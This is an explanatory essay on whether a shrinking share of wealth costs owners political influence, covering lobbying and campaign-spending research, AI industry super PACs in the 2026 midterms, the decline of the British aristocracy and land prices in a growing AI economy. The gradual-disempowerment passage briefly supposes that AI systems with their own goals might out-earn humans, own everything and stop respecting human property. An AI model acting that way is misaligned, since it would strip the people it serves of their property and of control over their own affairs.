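In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why people give so little if money can buy policy, a puzzle Tullock had raised decades earlier. Defence contractors and people connected with them gave about $13 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. They also reviewed around forty studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to work in the wrong direction. They concluded that most giving is a form of consumption, which people enjoy as a way of taking part in politics and do more of as their incomes rise.

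However, small payments don't prove that groups have little influence. Grossman and Helpman find that groups rarely give more than they need to have an effect. In the dam example, the supporters paid 8 for something worth 12 because nobody bid against them. A favour that did hardly any general harm would cost almost nothing. Low spending could therefore mean that money doesn't buy policy, or that it buys policy cheaply when no rival bids.

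In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Karam Kang (2016) estimated the returns directly. She combined data on federal energy bills from one two-year Congress with the industry's lobbying expenditure, and fitted a model in which firms choose how much to spend. Spending had a very small effect on a bill's chance of passing, but the bills were worth so much to the firms that the average return was over 130%.

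That pattern favours owners with large stakes. If one unit of lobbying raises the chance of success by one percentage point, it pays only when more than 100 units depend on the result. By year 50, nearly every reinvesting owner has that much to lose, even if there are ninety of them, but the consuming owner still doesn't. But Kang's estimates depend on her model of how firms behave, and one industry in one Congress is a narrow basis for a general rule.

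Random assignment gives firmer evidence about access, which lobbyists need before they can persuade anyone. In a field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members, all of whom were campaign donors. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the attendees would be donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when they knew this. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any policy, or whether larger donors pushed out smaller ones.

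The Cato Institute's review of *Lobbying and Policy Change* similarly argues that money doesn't bring victory but does assure "a place in the Washington game", and that the issues of the poor are missing from the agenda. The budget needed to take part seems to have been fairly modest. Citizens' groups took part in many of the 98 disputes, though they spent less than a fifth as much on lobbying as the average corporation or trade association. But business groups were more than twice as likely to have allies at the highest levels of government.

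If a competent lobbyist is enough to get a hearing, access looks like a threshold good for the consuming owner. Suppose a lobbyist costs 0.01 units in year 0 and the fee rises as fast as total wealth. By year 50 the fee is about 1.06 units. That is 2.4% of the owner's fortune, up from 0.1%, but the owner can still afford it. A senior official's time is harder to secure, because it doesn't increase with the number of people who can pay for a meeting.

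## Does outspending opponents win elections?

An owner who can't persuade an official can spend money trying to elect a different one, but each voter has one vote, however rich they are. Suppose ninety people in a hundred are consuming owners and ten are reinvesting owners. The consuming owners have 90% of the votes in both year 0 and year 50, whatever happens to their share of wealth. The reinvesting owners can use greater wealth to overcome that majority only if their spending changes how people vote or which candidates voters can choose from.

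### Why winners have more money

Candidates with more money usually win, partly because donors like to back winners. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign group, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 US midterm cycle. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that all 74 clear or likely favourites Fairshake supported won. In competitive races its side won only 10 of 18, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing causes.

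Raw figures can also make campaign spending look useless or even harmful. For example, suppose spending has no effect on votes in either of two districts. In one, an incumbent spends $1 million against an unknown with $100,000 and wins 70% of the vote. In the other, a popular challenger raises $2 million, and the alarmed incumbent raises $3 million and wins 52%. Comparing the two districts would wrongly suggest that challengers gain votes by spending more, while incumbents lose them.

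In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, Jacobson found that challengers' spending mattered much more than incumbents' in data from 1972 and 1974. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno later objected that incumbents spend most when they are in trouble, which hides the benefit of their spending. They tried to correct for this by using each incumbent's spending at the previous election to predict spending at the current one. One difficulty is that an incumbent who spent heavily last time may have been unpopular then and may still be unpopular now. Jacobson replied that their analysis was weak and that new evidence supported the original finding.

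### Separating money from popularity

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, looked only at US House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. Factors such as a candidate's speaking ability or the district's party leaning affect both elections about equally, so they drop out when we compare the change in spending with the change in votes. The estimated effect of challengers' spending was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, brought a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In a race with 200,000 voters, that is at most about 660 votes, at $150 or more each. Levitt concluded that spending has an extremely small effect, whichever candidate does the spending.

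But rematches are unusual. Voters have probably heard of both candidates by then, so the comparison is little help in estimating what the first $100,000 does for an unknown. Alan Gerber's *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* (1998) also contradicts Levitt. It uses factors that affect how much candidates spend but shouldn't otherwise affect the vote, and finds that incumbents' spending does win elections. Gerber thought that many more incumbents might lose if candidates had equal budgets.

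Experiments avoid these difficulties because researchers choose at random which voters a campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and found that contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine more experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. They found persuasion in only two rare situations. One was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters who might change their minds. The other was when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, though it later faded.

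These experiments test the effect of an additional leaflet, call or visit in a race where both sides are usually campaigning already. They don't test what happens if one side has no money and doesn't campaign. They also measure effects on whom people vote for, so a campaign might still gain by getting its supporters to turn out.

European evidence more strongly supports the view that spending wins votes. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020) collected data on all French legislative and UK general elections from 1993 to 2017. To separate the effect of money from that of popularity, they used changes in campaign funding rules, which affect candidates differently. If a new law restricts one source of money, candidates who relied on it have less to spend, for reasons unrelated to their popularity that year. They found that spending more per voter raised a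 candidate's share of the vote in both countries. In an earlier French study, *The Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche and Cagé (2018) estimated that a vote cost about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. They also found much lower returns for candidates of the extreme right.

### Enough to be heard, or more than the others?

Diminishing returns could explain much of the gap between €6 and $150 a vote. In a 2026 primary for a New York seat in the House, one campaign group spent more than $8.1 million against a single candidate. At around €6 a vote, that would have shifted over a million votes in a district with roughly 760,000 residents. French law limits what candidates can spend, so the French estimates come from campaigns where an extra euro may still introduce a candidate to new voters. Many American campaigns spend well past that point. But the countries differ in other ways,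 and none of these studies measures how the effect of money changes as spending rises within a single race.

Some evidence suggests that early money makes candidates known. Coleman (2001) describes earlier work with Paul Manna which found that spending strongly affected what voters knew and felt about candidates, especially House challengers, but didn't affect voters' trust or attention. Of the more than 5,000 people who challenged for House seats between 1972 and 2006, about half spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won. That could mean candidates need a minimum budget, or only that donors ignore hopeless candidates.

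Suppose a hearing with voters is a threshold good, so that making a candidate known costs 0.1 units in year 0 and spending more adds little. The consuming owner in the running example can pay this with 1% of their fortune. If the cost stays the same, they need only 0.23% of their fortune in year 50, and whatever the other owners spend beyond that cost is mostly wasted.

But voters have limited time, and other campaigns and commercial advertisers also bid for it. If the price of attention rises as fast as total wealth, making a candidate known costs about 10.6 units by year 50, which is 24% of the consuming owner's fortune and 0.1% of everyone else's. The owner could still pay for one campaign, but probably not for one in every election.

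A falling share of wealth weakens owners' influence over elections more if voters give each side attention in proportion to its spending and that attention decides their votes. If every owner spends the same fraction of wealth on elections, each side's share of attention then equals its share of wealth. Kalla and Broockman's results make it unlikely that votes in general elections follow attention so closely. This is less certain for primaries, where voters can't choose by party.

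### Capping what candidates spend

Spending limits can keep attention from going to whichever candidate spends the most. Jacobson's result suggests they could also protect incumbents, because they would restrict challengers' spending, which affects results more than incumbents' spending does. Gerber's result suggests that limits could instead help challengers.

Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, studied spending limits that Brazil introduced for mayoral elections. The formula for setting the limits had a break in it, so otherwise similar towns got stricter or looser limits. In towns with stricter limits, more candidates ran, and they were on average less wealthy and paid for less of their campaigns themselves. Mayors were also less likely to win re-election. The limits did not significantly improve policy in the short run, for example in schools or health care.

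In a 2017 draft, Avis and colleagues interpret the results with a contest model. Their findings suggest that large budgets affect elections partly before the campaign begins, by discouraging people from running. Experiments on voters can't detect this because they start after the candidates have entered the race.

A spending limit's effect on a consuming owner depends on how legislators adjust it as the economy grows. If it stays at 0.1 units, the owner can match the richest rival for fifty years. But if the price of attention has risen 106-fold, 0.1 units buys less than a hundredth of what it once did, and neither side can introduce an unknown candidate. If legislators raise the limit as fast as total wealth, it reaches 10.6 units, and matching a rival again takes 24% of the owner's fortune. In Bekkouche and Cagé's simulations, even small changes in French limits had a large effect on who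 won seats.

Limits on candidates also do little if other people can pay for the advertisements. US law limits how much a donor can give to a candidate for Congress, but super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Some nonprofit groups can also campaign without naming their donors.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

In 2026, the AI industry funded both sides of an internal dispute over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million (Sataua 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, the head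 of the AI company Anthropic (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The sums below come from Sataua and White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. They cover the whole election cycle, so some of the money went to primaries rather than general elections.

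| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, which wants more regulation, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
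| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group, $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

AI groups were on opposite sides in the first three races, and the side that spent less got the result it wanted in two of them. Even the New York result is hard to classify as a win or a loss. Leading the Future succeeded in keeping Bores, who had co-written a state law regulating AI, out of Congress. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Nobody knows whether Bores would have won if both networks had stayed out of the race.

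The November results are no clearer, because a national swing affected many races at once. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and in Sataua's tally of the most competitive races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Shortly before the election, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Because the groups spent more on Republicans, their candidates could have done badly even if every advertisement had helped.

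The AI groups also mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, which leaves few cases to learn from. Fairshake took part in more close races, but its 10 wins out of 18 are weak evidence either way. If money made no difference and each race were a coin toss, a group would still win ten or more about 41% of the time. The record also fits an underlying success rate anywhere from about 31% to 78%. That range assumes the races were independent, and it would be wider if their outcomes tended to move together.

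South Carolina suggests that spending more may lose a candidate votes when voters can see where the money comes from and dislike the source. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's support against her. On the same day, voters around the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Elections differ in this way from the contests in economic models, where spending more never lowers a side's chance of winning.

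Campaign groups that rarely change election results can still influence lawmakers who fear them. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress came from this fear, and that defeats like the one in Ohio have weakened it. The industry spent $64 million there to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores similarly warned that the attacks on him would discourage other politicians from regulating AI.

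A lawmaker is less likely to give in to a threat if someone else credibly promises to help. In year 50 the reinvesting owners can threaten to spend 10.6 units, or 0.1% of their wealth, in one district. The consuming owner would need almost a quarter of their own fortune to promise the lawmaker the same amount, and could hardly do so in several districts at once.

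## What happened to elites who stayed rich while their share shrank?

At the start of the Industrial Revolution, British landowners held most of the country's wealth and ran its government. Over the next two centuries they lost their dominance, though many of their descendants are still rich. People who write about AI have drawn opposite lessons from this.

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, warns that people who lived off the profits of an AI economy without contributing to it would resemble aristocrats, who lost their relative power even though they began with both the capital and control of the political system. Millidge thinks this was partly because capital changed form, from farmland to factories and railways. Most of the growth also came from new firms, so investors who held shares in every established business would have missed it.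 And because owners couldn't foresee where the gains would appear, much of the money went to founders and managers.

In the running example all owners earn the same return, so an owner who also fails to invest in the new industries would lose share even faster. But one reply to Millidge on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI systems loyal to their owners would weaken the parallel. Aristocrats with a given fraction of the capital would have done much better if the same fraction of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

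Matthew Barnett was more optimistic in a January 2025 comment on the announcement of the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that aristocrats lost influence as a class but didn't necessarily become worse off as individuals, because the world is not zero-sum, and that most other people gained. He thought humans could likewise prosper beside more powerful AI systems if the law protected their property. He reasoned that each of us is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most of us don't live in fear that they will rob us.

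Ian Turner replied that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat. He also asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns than humans and eventually own everything. The paper's authors didn't answer in that thread, but one of them, David Duvenaud, discussed the same history in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. As he understood it, the English aristocracy ended up "a little bit poorer in absolute terms" while the country became much richer. He doubted that people who neither produce anything nor make the decisions could count on others to respect their property, but said he had no "slam-dunk story" for how they would lose it.

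So Barnett and Duvenaud disagree partly about what happened to the aristocrats' money.

### Why landowners fell behind

Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, offer a theory in which landowners lose ground because they are impatient and enjoy leisure. Parents in their model want their children to be happy, and they choose how much effort to put into teaching them patience and a taste for leisure. Patience here means the weight a person gives to consumption later in life. The benefit of teaching a little more of it is proportional to

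log(income later in life / income earlier in life)

In a numerical example, an artisan earns 1 when young and 2 when older, so the logarithm of the ratio of later to earlier income is about 0.69. A landowner collects the same rent at every age, so the logarithm is zero and landowning parents have no reason to teach patience. They have a reason to teach their children to enjoy music or fox hunting, because most of the rent arrives whether or not the owner works.

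These differences have little effect on anyone's fortune until industry offers a good return on savings. Then the artisans start investing immediately. In the simulation the landowners never do, and the artisans' descendants overtake them without anyone taking the landowners' wealth. Doepke and Zilibotti stress that their theory predicts relative decline and not necessarily absolute decline, as in the running example.

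The result depends on poor financial markets. If people could borrow and lend freely, they could spread their consumption evenly over their lives in any occupation, and artisans would have no special reason to teach patience. The model rules out all borrowing for simplicity, although partial restrictions would be enough. It also assumes that landowners can't sell their land. This was nearly true of many large estates, whose owners were bound by a legal arrangement called entail. They could still mortgage the land, and one observer claimed in 1847 that they had mortgaged between half and two-thirds of England.

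The model also assumes that a family business earns more if its owner works hard, with the return rising from 0.35 to 0.42 per period in the simulation. This assumption would matter less with capable AI, since an AI manager could presumably earn the higher return for an owner who did no work. The owner's impatience would still matter, because an AI that followed an impatient owner's wishes would help them spend.

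There is decent evidence that landowners invested little. Doepke and Zilibotti report that landowners bought few government bonds or East India Company shares, although they were far richer than the merchants and clergymen who did buy them. The peerage and gentry made up about 1.4% of the population and 2.3% of the founders of large industrial firms between 1750 and 1850, so they look under-represented only relative to their wealth.

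It's harder to show that the landed elite avoided business as a matter of taste. Lack of time doesn't explain it well, since younger sons had no estates to run and still stayed out of business. Most Cambridge graduates came from landed families, and none in the records went into business or banking before 1850. Inexperience with industry is also a weak explanation, because 22% of industrialists' fathers were farmers. But a gentleman who went into trade might also lose the respect of his peers, and Doepke and Zilibotti concede that fear of this is difficult to distinguish from simply not wanting to work in trade.

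Their theory also predicts that industrialists' success undermines itself, because their grandchildren inherit the business, live off its profits and learn to enjoy leisure as landowners do. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family. They cite a study of 1,149 British business leaders in which third-generation owners did clearly worse than founders. If the heirs of reinvesting owners started to spend, the consuming owner's share would fall more slowly or stop falling. This wouldn't happen if the reinvesting owners were still alive, or if they had left AI systems with binding instructions to keep reinvesting.

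### Control went before the money

British landowners lost political control in stages. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many parliamentary seats that landowners had controlled and gave the vote to more of the middle class. Acts in 1867 and 1884 extended it to many workers, first in the towns and then in the countryside. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, stopped landlords from seeing how their tenants voted.

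The House of Lords, where peers sat by inheritance, could still block laws. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land and high incomes. The government called two elections, and the king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the old ones, so the Lords gave way. The Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords' veto over taxation and let them only delay most other bills.

The table compares these changes with changes in landed wealth. The early figures come from Doepke and Zilibotti. The later figures are averages for hereditary peers in today's money, from The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, and are based on official valuations of estates at death.

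| Period | Wealth | Political control |
|---|---|---|
| 1810 | The average gentleman has over three times as much as the average merchant or industrialist | Landed families dominate both houses |
| 1832–46 | Landowners still leave nearly all fortunes above £1 million | First Reform Act; repeal of the Corn Laws |
| 1867–85 | By 1875 the average gentleman has 16% less than the average merchant or industrialist | Second and Third Reform Acts; secret ballot |
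| 1911–18 | Peers' average wealth is close to its peak of over £20 million | Lords lose their veto; all men and most women over 30 get the vote |
| After 1945 | Peers' average falls to about £5 million | From 1949 the Lords can delay most bills for only a year |
| After 2008 | Peers' average recovers to nearly £15 million | Most hereditary peers have had no seat since 1999 |

Peers were therefore about as rich as they had ever been when they lost their veto, and their large absolute losses came later. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) found that peers' wealth did not fall, either in absolute terms or compared with other people's, during the agricultural depression of the 1870s, from which older histories date the decline. It dates serious decline from the Second World War. It also found that newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old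 landed peers, had raised the averages and hidden an earlier fall. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024) puts the start just after the First World War.

These figures cover personal wealth but leave out property held in family settlements, which included much of the land, so landed families could have lost more in the depression than they show. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27% over the next three decades.

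That fall in rents may have been a delayed result of landowners losing political control. In 1846, after a long campaign by manufacturers, a Parliament still full of landowners repealed the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Rents kept rising for about thirty years, until cheap American wheat arrived. British landowners had no tariff to protect them from it, whereas Germany's more powerful landowners got one in 1879.

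Inheritance tax links control and wealth more directly. The top rate rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% after the First World War and 80% after the Second. Suppose the consuming owner in the running example dies after thirty years and leaves everything to one heir. At 3% a year, the fortune has grown 2.4-fold. The heir gets about 2.2 times the original amount after an 8% tax, about 1.5 times after a 40% tax, and less than half after an 80% tax, which leaves the family poorer in absolute terms. A reinvesting owner's fortune grows about 17-fold over the same period, so even after an 80% tax the heir gets 3.5 times the original amount.

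Real families paid less than the top rates suggest, because those rates applied only to the largest estates and many owners gave wealth away early or put it in trusts. Bond and Morton cite the economist Neil Cummins's estimate that hidden wealth accounts for 20–32% of the apparent decline in the richest Britons' fortunes up to 1992.

Other rich people's share of wealth fell along with the aristocrats'. In *Where Is the Middle Class*, Cummins found that the richest 1% left 73% of all wealth at death in 1892 and 20% in 1992. Peers whose families had made their money in business also lost out, and ended up no richer than the old landed peers. Bond and Morton conclude that postwar politics and taxation did more damage than anything specific to aristocrats. The two world wars would probably have led to high taxes regardless of who sat in the House of Lords.

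This history only weakly supports the idea that aristocrats lost control because their share of wealth fell. They still held nearly all of the largest fortunes in 1832, when they had to give up seats. The eventual winners were mostly people with little money. If control had simply followed wealth, industrialists would have replaced landowners and kept taxes on large fortunes low. Instead, landowners lost the rules that had let a small minority outvote everyone else, and they then had to pay taxes that other people chose.

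Elites who sold land also lost more influence than money. The historian David Cannadine, quoted by Doepke and Zilibotti, compares the estate sales of the early twentieth century in scale to the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries. A family that sold an estate was paid for it but gave up its position as landlord to a few hundred local people, which mattered much less once those people could vote in secret. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland, so many families had probably moved much of their money out of land.

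### Countries with a shrinking share

Whole countries can also grow richer while their share falls. Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001) estimates that Britain's share of world output fell from about 8% in 1913 to a little over 3% in 1998, although its own output grew almost fivefold. Its share fell mainly because other countries industrialised and grew faster. Some critics also blamed British schools for teaching the middle classes to look down on business as aristocrats did.

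Britain kept its territory, its legal system and the power to set its own taxes. It founded the National Health Service in 1948, when its share of world output was well below the 1913 level. It has also kept the permanent seat and veto it got on the United Nations Security Council in 1945. Its position there resembles that of an owner who bought early and never had to buy again, because the seats aren't reassigned as economies grow.

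Britain mostly lost things that depended on its strength relative to other countries. From 1889 its policy was to have a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. By 1922 it had accepted naval equality with the United States, whose economy was by then several times larger. In 1956 it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal, and withdrew when the United States refused to support the pound. It also lost nearly all of its empire, although independence movements and the cost of two wars contributed at least as much to that as its falling share of world output.

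Britain had only a small share of the world's output in 1982, but it won the Falklands War against Argentina. Under the ratio form of a contest, only the two rivals' resources count, and Argentina had fewer. But Britain lost a series of fishing disputes with tiny Iceland, which ended in 1976. Fish mattered much more to Iceland than to Britain, and Iceland threatened to close a NATO base that Britain and its allies needed.

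The Netherlands did worse, at least for a time. It was Europe's leading trading power in the seventeenth century. By the late eighteenth century larger rivals had overtaken it, though its people were still among the richest in the world. French troops occupied it in 1795, and Napoleon annexed it in 1810. It regained independence in 1813, but Germany conquered it in five days in 1940. High incomes made life comfortable in peacetime but were little help when a much stronger neighbour invaded. Today the country is far richer than it was at the time of either invasion, and it relies on allies for much of its security.

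### Limits of the comparison

Britain is a favourable example of elite decline. Replies to Millidge mention the French royal family and the Qing dynasty, and many other landed elites lost their property or their lives in revolutions and land reforms. Survivors' heirs are easy to find and often still rich, so decline looks gentler than it usually was.

British aristocrats also had advantages that a consuming owner might lack. They kept their property rights. Peers with seats in the Lords couldn't vote in House of Commons elections or sit in the Commons, but their untitled sons and brothers could do both. Aristocrats could also work, and from the 1880s poorer ones increasingly took seats on company boards. Where AI systems do nearly all the work, an owner who runs short of money can't fall back on a job.

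They were also overtaken by people who wanted much the same things. The new industrialists copied their way of life, and their children married into aristocratic families. This limits what we can learn from the case about Barnett's AI systems with separate goals, which might have no interest in country houses or in joining the families that own them. It's less of a problem for the running example, where the reinvesting owners are human. But unlike the consuming owner, they don't want to spend, so they may see less point in protecting a way of life built on spending.

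The speed of the decline may also differ. Seventy-nine years passed between the first Reform Act and the Parliament Act, which gave landed families two or three generations to move their money and marry into new fortunes. In the running example, the consuming owner's share falls by almost half in the first ten years.

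## Who gets the land when supply is fixed?

Land was cheap between the world wars, and a British family that had sold its estate could probably have bought another. In a fast-growing AI economy, a family that sold its land might never be able to buy any again, because rival bidders would be getting richer faster than it was.

### Renting and owning

Suppose the world's land consists of 1,000 equal plots and nobody can make more. Each year every owner spends 1% of their wealth on renting plots. The rent adjusts until tenants want exactly 1,000 of them, so each owner gets

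plots = 1,000 × (1% of own wealth) / (1% of total wealth) = 1,000 × share of wealth

The 1% that everyone spends on land cancels out, so the result would be the same if everyone spent 5% or 20%. In year 0 of the running example, the consuming owner spends 0.1 units and rents 100 plots. By year 50, total spending on land has risen about 106-fold, and the owner's 1% rents only about four plots.

Even if they spent their whole annual budget of 3.1 units on rent, they would get only 28 plots. Renting the original 100 would cost 11.7 units a year, more than a quarter of their fortune.

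The consuming owner's share of the land falls more slowly if the reinvesting owners don't care much about land. They spend almost nothing on pleasure, so they may bid very little for a sea view. If they spend 0.01% of their wealth on land while the consuming owner spends 1%, the consuming owner rents 92% of it at the start and still rents 29% after fifty years. The reinvesting owners would bid much more for land that earned a return, such as a site for solar panels.

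Now suppose the consuming owner already owns and lives on 100 plots in year 0, in addition to the 10 units. Fifty years later they still own all 100 plots and pay no rent.

This works only if the owner can live on their other assets. If land values rise as fast as total wealth, nearly all of the 10% return on land is price growth, which an owner can spend only by selling or borrowing. Someone who owns only land, and sells enough each year that the value of the rest grows by only 3%, has about four plots left in year 50, the same as the tenant. Borrowing only delays the sale, because at 10% interest an unpaid loan grows about as fast as the land's value, and each year's new loan adds to the debt.

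### An annual land tax

The nineteenth-century American writer Henry George wanted governments to tax the rent of land but not the value of buildings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Georgism Work?* gives the example of a plot that costs $10,000 and rents for $500 a year. A tax that took all the rent would equal 5% of the price each year.

A milder tax would take a fifth of the rent. In year 0 the estate would rent for 0.1 units, so the tax would be 0.02 units, or 3% of what the consuming owner spends. By year 50 the tax would be about 2.3 units, or three-quarters of what the owner spends, and from year 55 it would exceed their entire budget.

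But they need not lose the whole estate. They can let 20 of the plots and use the income to pay the tax on all 100. This works every year because the rent and the tax rise together. If the tax takes all the rent, however, the owner in effect pays the market rent for every plot they live on and is no better off than a tenant.

| What the consuming owner does | Plots they can live on in year 50 |
|---|---|
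| Rents, spending 1% of wealth | 4 |
| Rents, spending their whole annual budget | 28 |
| Owns 100 plots from year 0, with no tax | 100 |
| Owns 100 plots, and a tax takes a fifth of the rent | 80 |
| Owns 100 plots, and a tax takes all the rent | 4 to 28 |
| Owns only land and sells some each year to live on | 4 |

Governments often tax the price of property, which could be much harsher. Buyers who expect rents to grow by 10% a year will pay for that future growth, so a plot might cost a hundred years' rent instead of twenty. A tax of 1% of the price would then take all the current rent.

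Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect taxes on fixed factors such as land and radio spectrum to become more important as AI advances. Land is attractive to tax because owners can't respond by producing less of it or moving it abroad. An owner who consumes would not necessarily lose from such a tax, because if the government divided the revenue equally among everyone, people with less land than average would gain.

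### What land prices have done since 1870

In the example, land prices keep up with total wealth, but historically they have sometimes lagged far behind. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) compiles house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Incomes grew substantially between the start of the First World War and the 1960s, yet the average house price after inflation was not much higher at the end of that period than just before the war, and it rose steeply only afterwards.

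To find out why, Knoll and colleagues separated the price of a house into the cost of building it and the price of the land underneath. They assumed that each has a weight of one half:

rise in house price = (rise in land price)^½ × (rise in building cost)^½

Between 1950 and 2012, house prices rose 3.3-fold and building costs 1.5-fold. If land has a weight of one half in house prices, this implies that land prices rose about 7.5-fold and account for 84% of the increase in house prices (½ × ln 7.5 / ln 3.3). The share is 76% with a weight of a quarter and 92% with a weight of three-quarters. Most of these land prices are inferred, but in four countries with separate records of land sales, the inferred prices moved closely with the recorded ones.

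Land doesn't always get more expensive. Residential land prices fell between the wars, and the average didn't return to its 1913 level until the 1970s. Someone who waited half a century to buy would have lost little except the rent they paid in the meantime. In a 2014 version of the paper, Knoll and colleagues linked the flat prices before the Second World War to large falls in transport costs, which brought more land within reach of cities.

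Over the long run, real house prices rose by only about 0.4% a year in Germany, compared with about 2% in Australia, Belgium, Canada and Finland. In Japan, they fell over the last two decades of the data. Farmland prices rose almost as fast as house prices, so the increase wasn't confined to cities.

More recent figures show that Australian land values have outgrown the economy. According to MacroBusiness' *Australia’s residential land bubble swells* (2025), the housing stock was worth twice annual output in 1988–89 and four times in 2024–25, while land's share of that value rose from 54% in 1990–91 to 75%. Residential land therefore went from roughly 1.1 times annual output to 3 times. Australia has more land per person than almost any other country, so buyers are presumably competing for land near jobs where they are allowed to build. In the United States, land made up about 40% of house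 values between 2012 and 2019. *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP Codes, and Census Tracts* puts land's share below 8% in the lowest 1% of counties and above 54% in the highest 1%.

### What stays scarce when machines do the work

The economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that growth would benefit landlords most, because nobody can make more land. In 2017, Korinek and Stiglitz applied this argument to machines. If machines can replace workers and people can always build more machines, something that can't be reproduced will eventually limit growth, and its owners will receive all the gains. In one of their scenarios, land is the limiting factor and human wages fall.

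Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree about the very long run. They presume that nearly all income will go to natural resources once solar panels and robot factories fill the world. But they think this may be a long way off, since only about 5% of world income now goes to natural resources, which show few signs of recovering their former importance. They take the figure from Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*.

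Even if land's share of income stays at 5%, a buyer would be priced out, because rents would grow 106-fold if total income did. If the share instead rises from 5% to 100%, rents rise another twentyfold, and the consuming owner's 1% of wealth would rent about a fifth of a plot in year 50 instead of four plots. The disagreement about timing matters a great deal to landlords and to governments hoping to fund themselves with land taxes, but a tenant falls behind rising rents either way.

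Trammell and Patel also distinguish between kinds of land. They imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the world's most beautiful beach but taking no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. Most of the value of such a house comes from the building or from being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. They point out that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. This is reassuring for an owner who consumes and wants a decent home, but less so for one whose savings are in a suburban house, who could keep it forever and still lose most of its relative value.

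In June 2026 the podcast host Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can). Imas thought a tax like George's would raise too little to support everyone, partly because of the declining value of being near other people. Trammell, like Christiano, expected the keenest savers to end up with most of the wealth, and he argued that their tastes would then determine what the economy produces. If so, the price of Montana pasture will depend mainly on whether owners who reinvest can use it.

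In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects human involvement to stay scarce. He describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-generated one by only 21%. He thinks richer people will spend more on teachers, nurses, performers and others whose presence is part of what they sell, though he grants in a footnote that land, energy and computing power may also absorb much income.

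If Imas is right, owners who consume can't protect themselves just by buying early. They can buy land in year 0 and keep it, but they can't buy a lifetime of attention from good teachers who haven't been born yet. They have to bid for that attention every year against owners whose wealth is growing faster than theirs.

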